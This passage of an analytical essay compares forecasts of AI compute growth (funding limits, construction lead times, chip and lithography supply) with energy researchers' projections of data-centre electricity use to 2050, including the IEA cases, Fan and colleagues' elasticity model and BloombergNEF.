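The commenter suspected that profit margins explained part of the difference. Nesov's calculation holds margins fixed, but chip designers could not charge as much once investment slowed. Nesov answered that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing all of them would let the same money buy 2.5 times as much compute, equal to 2.8 years of growth at the slower rate, but this could happen only once. If margins collapsed before 2030, the gain would come during the period of fast growth and make the later slowdown look sharper. According to a later comment on the post, Nvidia's margin is only about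 25% of the cost of a data centre, so removing it would add less than a year of growth.

Nesov did concede that spending could keep growing after 2028. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If the largest AI companies grew in the same way after 2028, one of them could pay for an $840 billion system in 2050, six times the price of the 2028 one. This adds roughly 1.1-fold annual growth in spending and brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Nesov and the commenter then agreed on growth of about 1.55-fold a year, which the commenter calculated as 1.3 × 1.2 and Nesov as 1.1 × 1.4.

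This agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on a steep fall in the price of chip area. If the chip area in a system grows 1.3-fold a year while spending on it grows 1.1-fold, the price per square millimetre has to fall by about 15% a year, or 17-fold between 2028 and 2045. Vanishing margins could account for a factor of 2.5, but the rest would have to come from lower manufacturing costs. Nesov expects manufacturing to become more complicated and doubts that its cost per unit of area will fall. If the price per unit of area stays constant, 1.1-fold annual growth in spending and 1.2-fold annual hardware gains increase compute by only 1.32-fold a year.

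| Growth a year after 2028 | Assumption | Increase over 22 years | Year in which compute is 2,000 times its 2028 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | spending grows 1.1-fold, price per unit of chip area is constant | 450-fold | 2055 |
| 1.40 | spending is flat, price-performance stays on trend | 1,600-fold | 2050 |
| 1.56 | chip area grows 1.3-fold, speed per unit of area 1.2-fold | 18,000-fold | 2045 |

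Another comment describes how price-performance could stay on its trend of improving 1.4-fold a year. Speed per unit of chip area would improve 1.25-fold a year, and the area bought per dollar would grow 1.1-fold a year. The growth in area per dollar would come from a gradual fourfold gain from lower Nvidia margins and a gain of about 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing. This is possible, but it requires larger savings on margins than Nesov thinks are available.

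Another commenter objected that if spending on chips levels off, so will the research budgets of the companies that design them, and hardware improvement could nearly stop. Nesov replied that semiconductor advances take many years, so the effects of the present boom have yet to appear, and that the 1.4 is more an anchor than a prediction. If price-performance did stall, every row of the table would be too high.

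Nesov thinks spending is more likely to crash in the early 2030s and then recover from a lower base than to follow a smooth path. Such a crash would greatly change a scenario's 2035 figure but would affect its 2050 figure less.

### Construction times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) also begins with investors who cannot be sure of their returns. Such investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but will pay for a smaller step and see how much revenue its products bring in before deciding on the next. The lead time for each step, from planning a project to releasing the model, grows with the size of the project.

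| Main constraint | One laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million–$1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

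Cloud companies rent out hundreds of chips at a few days' notice. Meta took six months to add 10,000 A100s to its research cluster. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years because equipment from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, arrives 12 to 18 months after the order and engineers then need time to install and tune it. Building a new factory takes about three years, and permits may add several more.

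Epoch AI concludes that lead times grow by about one year for each tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through the midpoints of the table has nearly that slope, but leaving out the last row reduces it to nine months. That row is also the hardest to apply to one laboratory, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, builds factories for many customers and can start before any one of them commits.

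OpenAI, for example, had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that kept growing about 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI puts the date later, at around 2035.

The rule of one year per tenfold does not obviously produce a five-year delay, since $15 billion is only 1.8 orders of magnitude below $1 trillion. A plain postponement would cost 1.8 years. In Epoch AI's extrapolation, however, the delays accumulate. One way to reproduce the result is to assume that when lead times have grown by one year, an expansion that used to take one year takes two. Then

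years needed = X/g + dX²/(2g)

where X is the increase in orders of magnitude (1.82), g is the original growth rate (0.34 orders a year) and d is the extra lead time per tenfold, in years. With d = 1 this gives 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 years from mid-2025. Growth slows along the way from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.3-fold.

The article is inconsistent about d. Most of the argument assumes that lead times lengthen by a full year per tenfold increase, but near the end the article says they might lengthen by "4 months instead of 8 months". Under the same formula, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2034 and four months would put it in 2032.

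Epoch AI lists other reasons to doubt that growth will slow. Investors might learn to judge returns before a product is on sale, using better benchmarks or measured links between compute and economic output. Builders can sometimes work much faster, as xAI did when it completed the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could pay for a crash programme. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but is less confident about how large it will be.

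Overlapping projects are a more serious difficulty. If a company starts its next site before it has seen revenue from the last one, longer lead times delay each site but the delays do not compound, and the total delay is closer to 1.8 years than to five. Developers already overlap projects to some extent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, counts over a terawatt of requests for large grid connections in the United States, up from half a terawatt in December 2025. Most are highly speculative, and filing a request costs far less than building, so the queue is evidence of overlap only in the early stages of projects.

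### Wafers, packaging and memory

Chip supply would limit growth even if investors had unlimited money and patience. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) was written for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Dean gets this rate by multiplying yearly growth of 1.35-fold in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold in chip production.

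Efficiency here means speed per unit of chip area. Dean projected that Nvidia's standard chip in 2027 would be six times as fast as an H100 but contain 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years. Separating efficiency from chip size matters because a larger chip uses up more of a factory's output.

Production involves several stages, and the slowest sets the pace:

- Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories print chips. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most suitable production lines in 2023. Dean calculated that even if AI production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027.
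- Advanced packaging joins processors to memory through very dense connections. Dean expected capacity to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. The result is about 1.65.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. The same reasoning again gives 1.65.

Packaging and memory therefore limit production growth to 1.65-fold a year while spare wafer capacity lasts. Dean expects wafers to become the limit after 2027 and slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency still improved 1.35-fold a year, the compute produced would grow about 1.7-fold a year. This slowdown could happen even if investors remained confident.

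The spare capacity does seem to be running out. AI chips account for around a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*), whereas AI once used 3% of the advanced lines. The comparison is rough because revenue also includes packaging and older production lines.

The stage of supply that limits growth can change quickly. In an interview summarised by Wallstreetcn (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel compared the problem to whack-a-mole. He said high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs four times as many wafers as ordinary memory. He expected lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto a wafer, to become the lasting limit after 2028, rather than power, which data centres could generate themselves.

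### The check against lithography machines

Chipmakers need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to make the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes these machines. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), a supplement to a scenario about Europe's position in AI, tests its projection against the number of these machines.

The forecast counts data-centre power, starting from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026. It projects annual growth falling from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world would have about 370 GW. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project had projected 435 GW by 2030. An early draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the project's updated figure as 300 GW by 2030, extended to 373 GW in 2031 by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens as it nears a ceiling.

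The final growth rate of 1.25 therefore comes from the last step of a fitted curve, not from a calculation of what factories could build in 2031. This makes little difference to the 2031 total, but it leaves growth after 2031 undetermined. A logistic curve through 30, 300 and 373 GW would level off near 520 GW, whereas capacity that kept growing 1.25-fold a year would pass that level in 2033 and continue to rise.

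The lithography check runs as follows:

1. From an estimate by Patel, Europe 2031 assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031.
2. If they printed nothing but AI chips from 2026 onwards, the chips could fill 780–870 GW of data centres.
3. Phones, ordinary computers and other products also need EUV. If AI received half the capacity, the total would be 390–430 GW.
4. The projected 373 GW is below this range.

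The comparison is slightly too strict in one respect, because 30 of the 373 GW already existed in early 2026. New chips have to supply only about 343 GW, plus enough to replace retired chips. Excluding replacements, the 343 GW is 39–44% of the machines' total capacity.

The weak step is AI's assumed share of EUV capacity. Enverus, an energy analytics company, estimates that AI took 20–25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will take about 30% in 2030, with most of the growth coming from additional machines. If the share were 30% throughout, the machines would support only 234–261 GW of new AI data centres. The upper bound that Europe 2031 calls conservative requires AI to at least double its present share.

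The two are closer on annual output. Enverus projects AI chip production of 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. Its figure of 1.2 GW for 2023 is near the rated power of the chips sold that year, so Enverus probably counts only the chips and not the rest of the data centre. With the multiplier of 2.5 used earlier, 25 GW of chips would fill about 62 GW of data centres. Europe 2031 adds 73 GW in 2031. The projection looks attainable, but by a smaller margin than the check suggests.

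ASML could also raise the ceiling. Patel expected it to make fewer than 100 EUV machines a year. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that the company has since announced plans for about 30% more capacity to make standard EUV machines in 2027.

### One company or the whole world

A growth rate of 1.4 in one of these arguments and 1.25 in another cannot be compared directly, because they describe different things.

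| Argument | What grows | Growth a year before the slowdown | Growth a year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | FLOP/s of one training system | 3.55 | 1.4, or 1.55 after the exchange |
| Lead times | one laboratory's stock of compute, in dollars | 2.2 | about 1.3 at $1 trillion |
| Wafers, packaging and memory | world production of AI compute, in H100e | 2.2 | about 1.7 after 2027 |
| Lithography | power of the world's AI data centres | 2.2 | 1.25 by 2031 |

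The last row changes most when the figures are converted to compute growth. If chips keep doing 40% more computation per joule each year, power growth of 1.25-fold a year means compute growth of 1.75-fold a year. The supply arguments then imply faster compute growth in the 2030s than the funding argument does, even though they include the lowest number in the table.

The lead-time argument does not cover training runs. Epoch AI notes that laboratories could enlarge their training runs 5-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. A single company's compute can also grow faster than the world's stock. In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. This figure is unrelated to the 3.4-fold past growth in Europe 2031, which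 refers to the power of all AI data centres.

A modeller who wants a world total cannot just use Nesov's 1.4, because the 2026 training system in the post equals only about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Companies could stop building larger training systems and still buy more chips every year to serve customers. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that revenue from AI infrastructure will grow 21% a year for training and 39% a year for running models from 2025 to 2030. Combined revenue would grow about 31% a year. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, compute purchases would grow about 1.8-fold a year for the world, but 1.7-fold for training alone.

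### Spending and supply in late 2026

Spending has not levelled off yet, and Nesov did not expect it to by now. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor's memo, puts capital spending by the four largest cloud companies at about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025.

The largest training systems, however, appear to be falling behind the trend. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had calculated that a 2026 system could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. About half of all notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a larger run may exist. A laboratory may also choose to use its chips for something other than a single very large run.

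Plans for 2028 also suggest a slowdown. Nesov estimated that one company would have a 5 GW site that year if the trend held, at a cost of about $200 billion, but thought 2 GW more likely. Epoch AI lists the largest sites planned for the first half of 2028 at 1.7 to 2.3 GW. At Nesov's price per gigawatt, the biggest would cost about $90 billion.

The best evidence for the funding argument is a SemiAnalysis forecast. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the firm lowered its projection of world spending on AI chips to $758 billion in 2028 and $923 billion in 2030, the latter a 40% cut. Spending would grow by an average of 10% a year between those dates, matching the 1.1-fold annual growth that Nesov and the commenter settled on. The main reasons for the cut were tighter financing and slower growth in the leading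 laboratories' revenue from subscriptions and other recurring sources. This is the mechanism Nesov described. A delay to 5.8 GW of American data centres, originally due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, mattered less.

*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes most of the cut in SemiAnalysis's spending forecast to lower prices, with cheaper HBM and thinner margins at Nvidia. The forecast area of silicon falls much less than spending. So the commenter was right that slower investment would squeeze margins, and compute would slow less than the dollar figures imply. The gain in compute per dollar would come before 2030, as Nesov said it might, and would do little for growth after that.

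While others have become more cautious, BloombergNEF has raised its projection for the capacity of American data centres of all kinds in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW, according to *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, a post on an investors' forum.

The lead-time model has been the least accurate so far. If each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times, the formula above predicts that OpenAI's compute will grow about 2-fold in the first year and 1.75-fold in the second. Epoch AI reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI also forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would mean its power grew about 2.5-fold a year if it reached 12 GW. Waits for equipment are long, and Tomales Bay Capital gives more than 160 weeks for transformers, but they have not yet slowed the richest buyers,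 who may be able to outbid others for sites and equipment.

World chip supply has run somewhat ahead of Dean's forecast, which was for 11 million H100e to be produced in 2025 and 25 million in 2026. Buyers acquired 13.7 million in 2025, and 2.5-fold growth would bring the 2026 figure to about 34 million. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the compute it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when it reached 2 million H100e. Packaging and memory did not prevent this increase. Dean's wafer limit applies only after 2027, so these figures do not test it.

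Demand has not limited compute growth so far either. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This is more consistent with a shortage of chips than a lack of customers, though users may want many more tokens without paying enough to finance the next round of construction.

The power figures in the Europe 2031 forecast may already be somewhat high. Europe 2031 takes 2.2-fold a year as the current rate of power growth. The world's compute most recently grew 2.6-fold a year, and dividing that by annual efficiency gains of 1.4-fold gives power growth of about 1.9-fold.

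Energy forecasters expect a much slower expansion. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an IEA analysis in which grids, rather than chips, are the bottleneck. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. The AI Futures Project's 300 GW would be ten times the capacity of early 2026. Tripling in five years is average growth of 1.25-fold a year, and Europe 2031 does not expect growth to slow to that rate until 2031.

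## The view that past electricity use should bound the projection

Energy researchers usually project data centres' electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Power stations and grids last for decades, and many national climate targets fall in 2050, so planners need figures well beyond the next few years. Some researchers distrust growth rates measured during a boom and would rather bound the projection using a longer record, including years when data centres did far more computing with almost no increase in electricity use.

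Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (June 2026), apply this idea to the whole world up to 2050. Their starting point is a simple relation:

growth factor of electricity use = growth factor of computing services ÷ growth factor of efficiency

If data centres provide twice the services at twice the efficiency, their electricity use does not change. Something close to this happened between 2010 and 2017. Operators moved work from small server rooms into very large data centres and spent less electricity on cooling, while hardware and software improved. Later in the decade, demand grew faster than efficiency. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025), data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, after five years of 12% annual growth.

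The choice of period therefore greatly affects the projection. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. At the growth rate of the flat years, they would use about the same amount in 2050, whereas growth of 12% a year would take them past 8,000 TWh. Fan and colleagues calibrate their lower bound to the flat years and their upper bound to the period of faster growth.

### The IEA's four cases

Fan and colleagues take their projections for the years before 2030 from the IEA, whose Base Case follows the industry's expected server shipments. The IEA's Lift-Off scenario assumes faster uptake of AI and fewer supply problems, and Headwinds assumes slower uptake and tighter bottlenecks. High Efficiency assumes better hardware and software, and its projection falls between Headwinds and the Base Case. The table combines the growth rates and 2035 figures that Fan and colleagues cite with the 415 TWh used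 in 2024.

| IEA case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) | Growth a year, 2024–2030 | Growth a year, 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 670 | 700 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Base | 945 | 1,200 | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Lift-Off | 1,260 | 1,700 | 20.4% | 6.2% |

All three cases slow abruptly in 2030. Even in Lift-Off, growth falls by more than two-thirds.

In its 2026 update the IEA left the central figure almost unchanged, at 950 TWh in 2030. It now considers the more aggressive near-term cases less likely, because bottlenecks have tightened despite booming investment. Its slide deck *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists these bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. The IEA says electricity use could be higher than projected after 2030, since investment may clear the bottlenecks and people may take up more energy-intensive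 uses of AI. It hasn't quantified this possibility, which nonetheless makes the sharp slowdown in the table harder to defend.

The IEA's main energy scenarios in November 2026 also changed little from the year before, according to *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief.

Recent data fit the Base Case for data centres as a whole. Their electricity consumption grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected, while the world's total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The fit is less certain for AI. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, so its growth would have to halve almost at once to match the IEA's expectation that it will triple by 2030. Epoch AI's chip counts suggest even faster growth. By those counts, the stock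 of compute tripled in 2025, which would need about twice the power with efficiency improving 1.4-fold. Some of the gap may be due to delays in installing chips and to AI chips in buildings that the IEA does not class as AI-focused.

Construction plans also suggest that the Base Case is modest. The Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026) reports in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* that the IEA's November outlook counts fewer than 100 large AI projects with a combined demand of 50 GW. At a load factor of 70%, they would use about 307 TWh a year. That is two-thirds of the 465 TWh that the IEA expects all the world's data centres to add between 2025 and 2030, though some of the projects were already partly running in 2025.

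### From past electricity use to elasticities

To extend their projection beyond 2030, Fan and colleagues need a link between data-centre electricity use and something that other researchers already project to 2050. They use the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which combines scores for telecommunications, education and online public services, as a measure of how digital a society is. They average the scores of 102 countries, weighted by population, to get a figure for each world region.

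For electricity, they took regional estimates for 2010 to 2018 from a study by Masanet and colleagues, and for 2020, 2023 and 2024 from the IEA. They left out 2019, 2021 and 2022 as "fog years" without consistent data. They then fitted this equation to the regions:

Δln(electricity) = β × Δln(digital index) + regional residual

Here Δln is the change in a quantity's natural logarithm over about five years. The elasticity β is the percentage change in electricity use that goes with a 1% rise in the index. The residual is the part of a region's growth in electricity use that the common β does not explain.

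They estimated β separately for two periods:

- In the efficiency-dominant period, 2010 to 2017, β averages −0.5. Fan and colleagues took the mean of the results for 2010–2015 and 2012–2017. The negative sign comes from Europe, where electricity use fell.
- In the demand-dominant period, from 2020, β is 7.5. They extended the data by one year to 2025 to get another five-year interval.

Fan and colleagues start the projection from the IEA's regional figures for 2030. At each later step, they multiply the growth in the digital index by β and add the region's residual, which they hold constant.

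Projected electricity use in 2050 depends heavily on the elasticity, β. If the index rises 20% between 2030 and 2050, and residuals are ignored, a β of −0.5 multiplies electricity use by 1.2^−0.5, or 0.91, while a β of 7.5 multiplies it by 1.2^7.5, or 3.9. Starting from 945 TWh in 2030, electricity use in 2050 would be about 860 TWh in the first case and 3,700 TWh in the second.

### The five pathways

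The growth of the index is based on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about population, income and international cooperation that climate researchers use as common background. SSP1 describes a turn to sustainability, SSP2 a continuation of historical patterns, SSP3 a world of rival nations, SSP4 growing inequality, and SSP5 rapid growth based on fossil fuels. In an earlier study, Fan and other colleagues estimated how the digital index would develop under each pathway, using income per head, population and research spending.

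Across the five pathways, data centres use between 1,800 and 5,000 TWh in 2050. SSP5 gives the highest demand and SSP3 the lowest. In SSP2, the middle pathway, the central figure is 2,500 TWh, with bounds of 770 and 4,300 TWh. The central figure is about 5% of total electricity demand in 2050 under the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is 50,000 TWh.

Fan and colleagues conclude that developments within the data-centre industry create more uncertainty than the choice of pathway. The totals support this, since the highest figure for SSP2 is 5.6 times the lowest, while totals differ across pathways by a factor of only 2.8. Varying only population and income, as is common in energy studies, would miss most of the spread.

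The result does not hold everywhere. The industry's own development matters more in North America and Europe, but the socioeconomic pathway matters more in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa. The regional comparison is also hard to interpret, because Fan and colleagues describe the industry range as running from the lowest to the highest bound across all pathways, so it includes some of the difference between pathways.

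The regional figures show a gap in energy models, which usually count data centres as part of commercial buildings. In SSP2, North American data centres use around 1,200 TWh in 2050, but a leading model of building energy use gives only 987 TWh for all the region's commercial buildings in the same pathway. Fan and colleagues therefore want energy statistics and models to treat data centres as a separate sector.

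### Where the slowdown comes from

In SSP2, electricity use grows 14.7% a year until 2030 and 4.9% a year from then until 2050. The second rate is the same as in the IEA's Base Case for 2030 to 2035 because Fan and colleagues set their central estimate by reference to the IEA's 1,200 TWh for 2035.

The bounds are also close to what the IEA's growth rates would give. If each case in the table kept its 2030–2035 growth rate until 2050, Headwinds would reach about 800 TWh, the Base Case 2,500 and Lift-Off 4,200. The published figures for SSP2, the middle pathway, are 770, 2,500 and 4,300. For that pathway, the regression therefore adds little to an extrapolation of the IEA's rates. It contributes more to the differences between regions and between pathways.

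Data-centre electricity use grew about 12% a year in the demand-dominant period, but the upper bound grows only 6–8% a year after 2030, depending on whether one starts from the Lift-Off or the Base figure. At 12% a year from the Base figure, consumption would reach about 9,100 TWh in 2050, above the upper bound. The upper bound grows more slowly because digital development slows. The UN index cannot exceed 1, so a region that already scores 0.9 can gain at most 11%. At an elasticity of 7.5, that gain would multiply its electricity use by 2.2, after which only the residual could add growth. The method therefore includes a slowdown that depends on how governments score for telecommunications, schooling and online services.

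The central figure of 2,500 TWh is also higher than an even mixture of the two periods would give. Ten years of growth at the upper-bound rate and ten at the lower-bound rate would lead to about 1,800 TWh, the geometric mean of 770 and 4,300. Reaching 2,500 takes roughly 14 years at the higher rate and 6 at the lower. Fan and colleagues place the central figure almost halfway between the bounds in terawatt-hours, which gives more weight to demand.

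None of these bounds includes what some AI forecasters expect. The AI Futures Project's 300 GW of AI data centres in 2030 would use about 1,840 TWh a year at a load factor of 70%, more than all data centres use in 2035 under Lift-Off. The 370 GW that Europe 2031 projects for 2031 would use nearly 2,300 TWh, close to Fan and colleagues' central figure for 2050. Those forecasts may well be too high, but a range that excludes them cannot serve as an outer limit.

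### Extending short-run rates in Europe

Other researchers extend growth rates to 2050 without a statistical model. Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos (2026), in *Powering the Future of AI*, built 21 pathways for European data centres to study their effect on the continent's power system. Total capacity is 16 GW today, and they began with three forecasts for 2030: 27 GW from the IEA, 30.4 GW from the market analysts ICIS and 35 GW from McKinsey. Each forecast has seven variants. Four follow the IEA's cases, and in the other three capacity shrinks for a time between 2035 and 2045.

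In the IEA Base pathway, capacity grows 11% a year to 2030, 10% to 2035, 5% to 2040 and 2.5% to 2050. The last three rates are assumptions, and their combined effect is

27 GW × 1.10⁵ × 1.05⁵ × 1.025¹⁰ = 71 GW

Capacity rises 2.6-fold between 2030 and 2050, the same multiple as in the central estimate of Fan and colleagues. If growth of 10% lasted five years longer and each later step were delayed by five years, capacity in 2050 would be 101 GW, or 42% more. If growth of 10% lasted until 2050, capacity would reach 182 GW.

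Across the 21 pathways, AI adds between 73 and 723 TWh to Europe's electricity demand in 2050. Hemmati and colleagues argue that this range captures nearly all plausible market conditions, but its low end may assume too little growth to 2030. Their Headwinds scenario has growth of 3% a year over that period, while the global electricity figures cited by Fan and colleagues imply 8.3%. This may be partly because the first rate is for capacity and the second is for consumption.

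The pathways with a contraction include a possibility that smooth growth curves leave out, and they show why planners care about the low end of the demand range. In the ICIS versions, Europe builds power stations to supply data centres, and the data centres then close. Electricity in 2050 costs €2–4 per megawatt-hour more than in the pathway without a contraction, even though peak demand is lower.

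The European figures also show that a global total does little to constrain the estimate for any one region. In SSP2, Fan and colleagues put Asia Pacific's data centres at 30% of 3,547 TWh, or about 1,060 TWh. Subtracting North America's 1,200 TWh as well leaves roughly 1,290 TWh for Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa together. The moderate ICIS pathway has 280 TWh for AI in Europe alone.

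### BloombergNEF's figure for 2050

The energy research company BloombergNEF (2026) projects in its *New Energy Outlook* that data centres will use a tenth of the world's electricity in 2050. The projection is from its Economic Transition Scenario, in which cost and demand drive investment, rather than climate targets. The press release is inconsistent with this share, because the same sentence gives data-centre demand in 2050 as 1,114 TWh, or 3.6% of the total, and as a tenth of the electricity consumed worldwide.

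Judging by the release's other figures, the 1,114 TWh is probably for a year before 2050. Data centres used 500 TWh in 2025, or 1.9% of demand, so the world used about 26,300 TWh. BloombergNEF expects demand to grow 69% by 2050, to about 44,500 TWh, and a tenth of that is roughly 4,400 TWh. If 1,114 TWh is 3.6% of demand, total demand is about 30,900 TWh, which the world would pass in the early 2030s if demand grew as BloombergNEF expects.

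The previous edition supports this reading. It projected that data centres would use 1,200 TWh in 2035 and 3,700 TWh in 2050, according to the news site Rinnovabili. Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants* gives the 2050 share as 8.7% and adds that BloombergNEF called its estimates "somewhat uncertain and subject to revision". Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* reports that BloombergNEF raised its projection for American data centres in 2035 by 36%, to 106 GW, between April and December 2025.

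BloombergNEF's earlier edition and the IEA's Base Case both project 1,200 TWh in 2035. BloombergNEF then projects growth of 7.8% a year, reaching 3,700 TWh in 2050, while Fan and colleagues project about 5% a year, reaching 2,500 TWh. The difference comes from a gap of less than three percentage points in annual growth, in years for which nobody has data.

### How much the elasticities can bear

The regression uses very few observations. It covers five or six regions, with one interval for the demand-dominant period and two intervals, overlapping from 2012 to 2015, for the efficiency-dominant period. However, each period draws mainly on a single source, so the switch from Masanet and colleagues to the IEA does not itself create apparent growth.

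A high elasticity also makes the result sensitive to small errors in the index. World data-centre electricity use rose from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025. An elasticity of 7.5 matches this growth if the index rose about 8%. If the index had risen 10%, the elasticity would be about 6.1, and the earlier example with a 20% rise by 2050 would give 2,900 TWh instead of 3,700 TWh.

It is also doubtful that digital development caused the growth. The equation has no constant term, so β absorbs growth that all regions share. After 2022 that included the AI boom, which had little to do with the quality of online public services. Data centres also serve customers in other countries. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Ireland as an example. They reply that it matters less for whole world regions and that the residual captures what remains. But the projection then depends heavily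 on the residual. If it were 0.2 in a region, electricity use there would multiply by 2.2 over four five-year steps without any digital development.

Fan and colleagues tested one part of this assumption by letting regions converge towards the world average. One case based convergence on population, another based it on income, and a third moved demand towards regions with cleaner electricity. The population and income cases changed the results most in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa, where the results fell outside the range of the five pathways.

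Fan and colleagues generally respond to doubts about the statistics by saying that they use the elasticities to construct scenarios, not for statistical inference. The historical record is too short for a conventional econometric model, and they call theirs a heuristic. This is a fair answer to requests for significance tests, but it does not make the bounds realistic, and readers will treat 770 and 4,300 TWh as limits on what is likely. They themselves cite a warning by Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet against averaging key parameters over long periods in fast-moving technologies. Holding an elasticity constant from 2030 to 2050 comes close to doing that.

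There are better arguments for a low bound than for this particular number. The IEA reports that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so efficiency could again improve faster than demand grows. In the same update, it reports that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, which is why consumption has kept rising. Fan and colleagues also point to reports of unused data centres, especially in China, as a sign that construction has outpaced demand. However, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens is outgrowing capacity, which suggests that such overbuilding was not widespread in 2026.

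Part of the saving that kept consumption flat after 2010 cannot happen again. Hemmati and colleagues cite IEA figures that put Europe's average power usage effectiveness at 1.45 today and 1.29 in 2030. The ratio cannot fall below 1, so after 2030 better cooling and power supply could save at most another 22%. The savings needed for a second flat period would have to come almost entirely from chips and software.

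### From terawatt-hours to compute

A projection in terawatt-hours contains no figure for compute. To obtain one, a modeller must add the share of electricity that goes to AI and a path for energy efficiency:

delivered compute (FLOP/s) = electricity per year (Wh) ÷ 8,760 hours × AI share × operations delivered per joule consumed

Hemmati and colleagues report forecasts that put AI's share of future European capacity at 50–70%. The table applies the 70% figure to the whole world. Efficiency starts at 5 × 10¹¹ delivered operations per joule in early 2026 and improves for 24 years, with the table showing three rates of improvement.

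| Electricity in 2050, SSP2 | Efficiency +10% a year | Efficiency +20% a year | Efficiency +40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 TWh | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP/s | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s |
| 2,500 TWh | 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP/s | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s |
| 4,300 TWh | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s |

Varying electricity use between its bounds changes projected compute by a factor of 5.6, while varying the efficiency rates changes it by a factor of more than 300, so even a perfect forecast of electricity use would leave most of the uncertainty about compute.

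The rows and columns are also related. The lower bound assumes that efficiency keeps up with demand, so it fits the right-hand column better than the left. At 770 TWh and 40% a year, data centres would deliver about seven times as much compute as at 4,300 TWh and 20% a year. Low electricity use therefore does not imply little compute. Cheaper operations may in turn lead people to buy more of them. An elasticity to digital development cannot represent that response, so a model with prices is needed.

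## The view that a model should calculate the slowdown

A growth path fixed by hand does not change when growth affects prices or incomes. If data centres buy more chips and electricity, prices may rise and discourage further purchases. If chips get cheaper, people may use more of them. If AI does more of the world's work, investors will have more income to spend on computing. Some energy modellers and economists therefore describe these effects in equations and calculate the growth rate from them.

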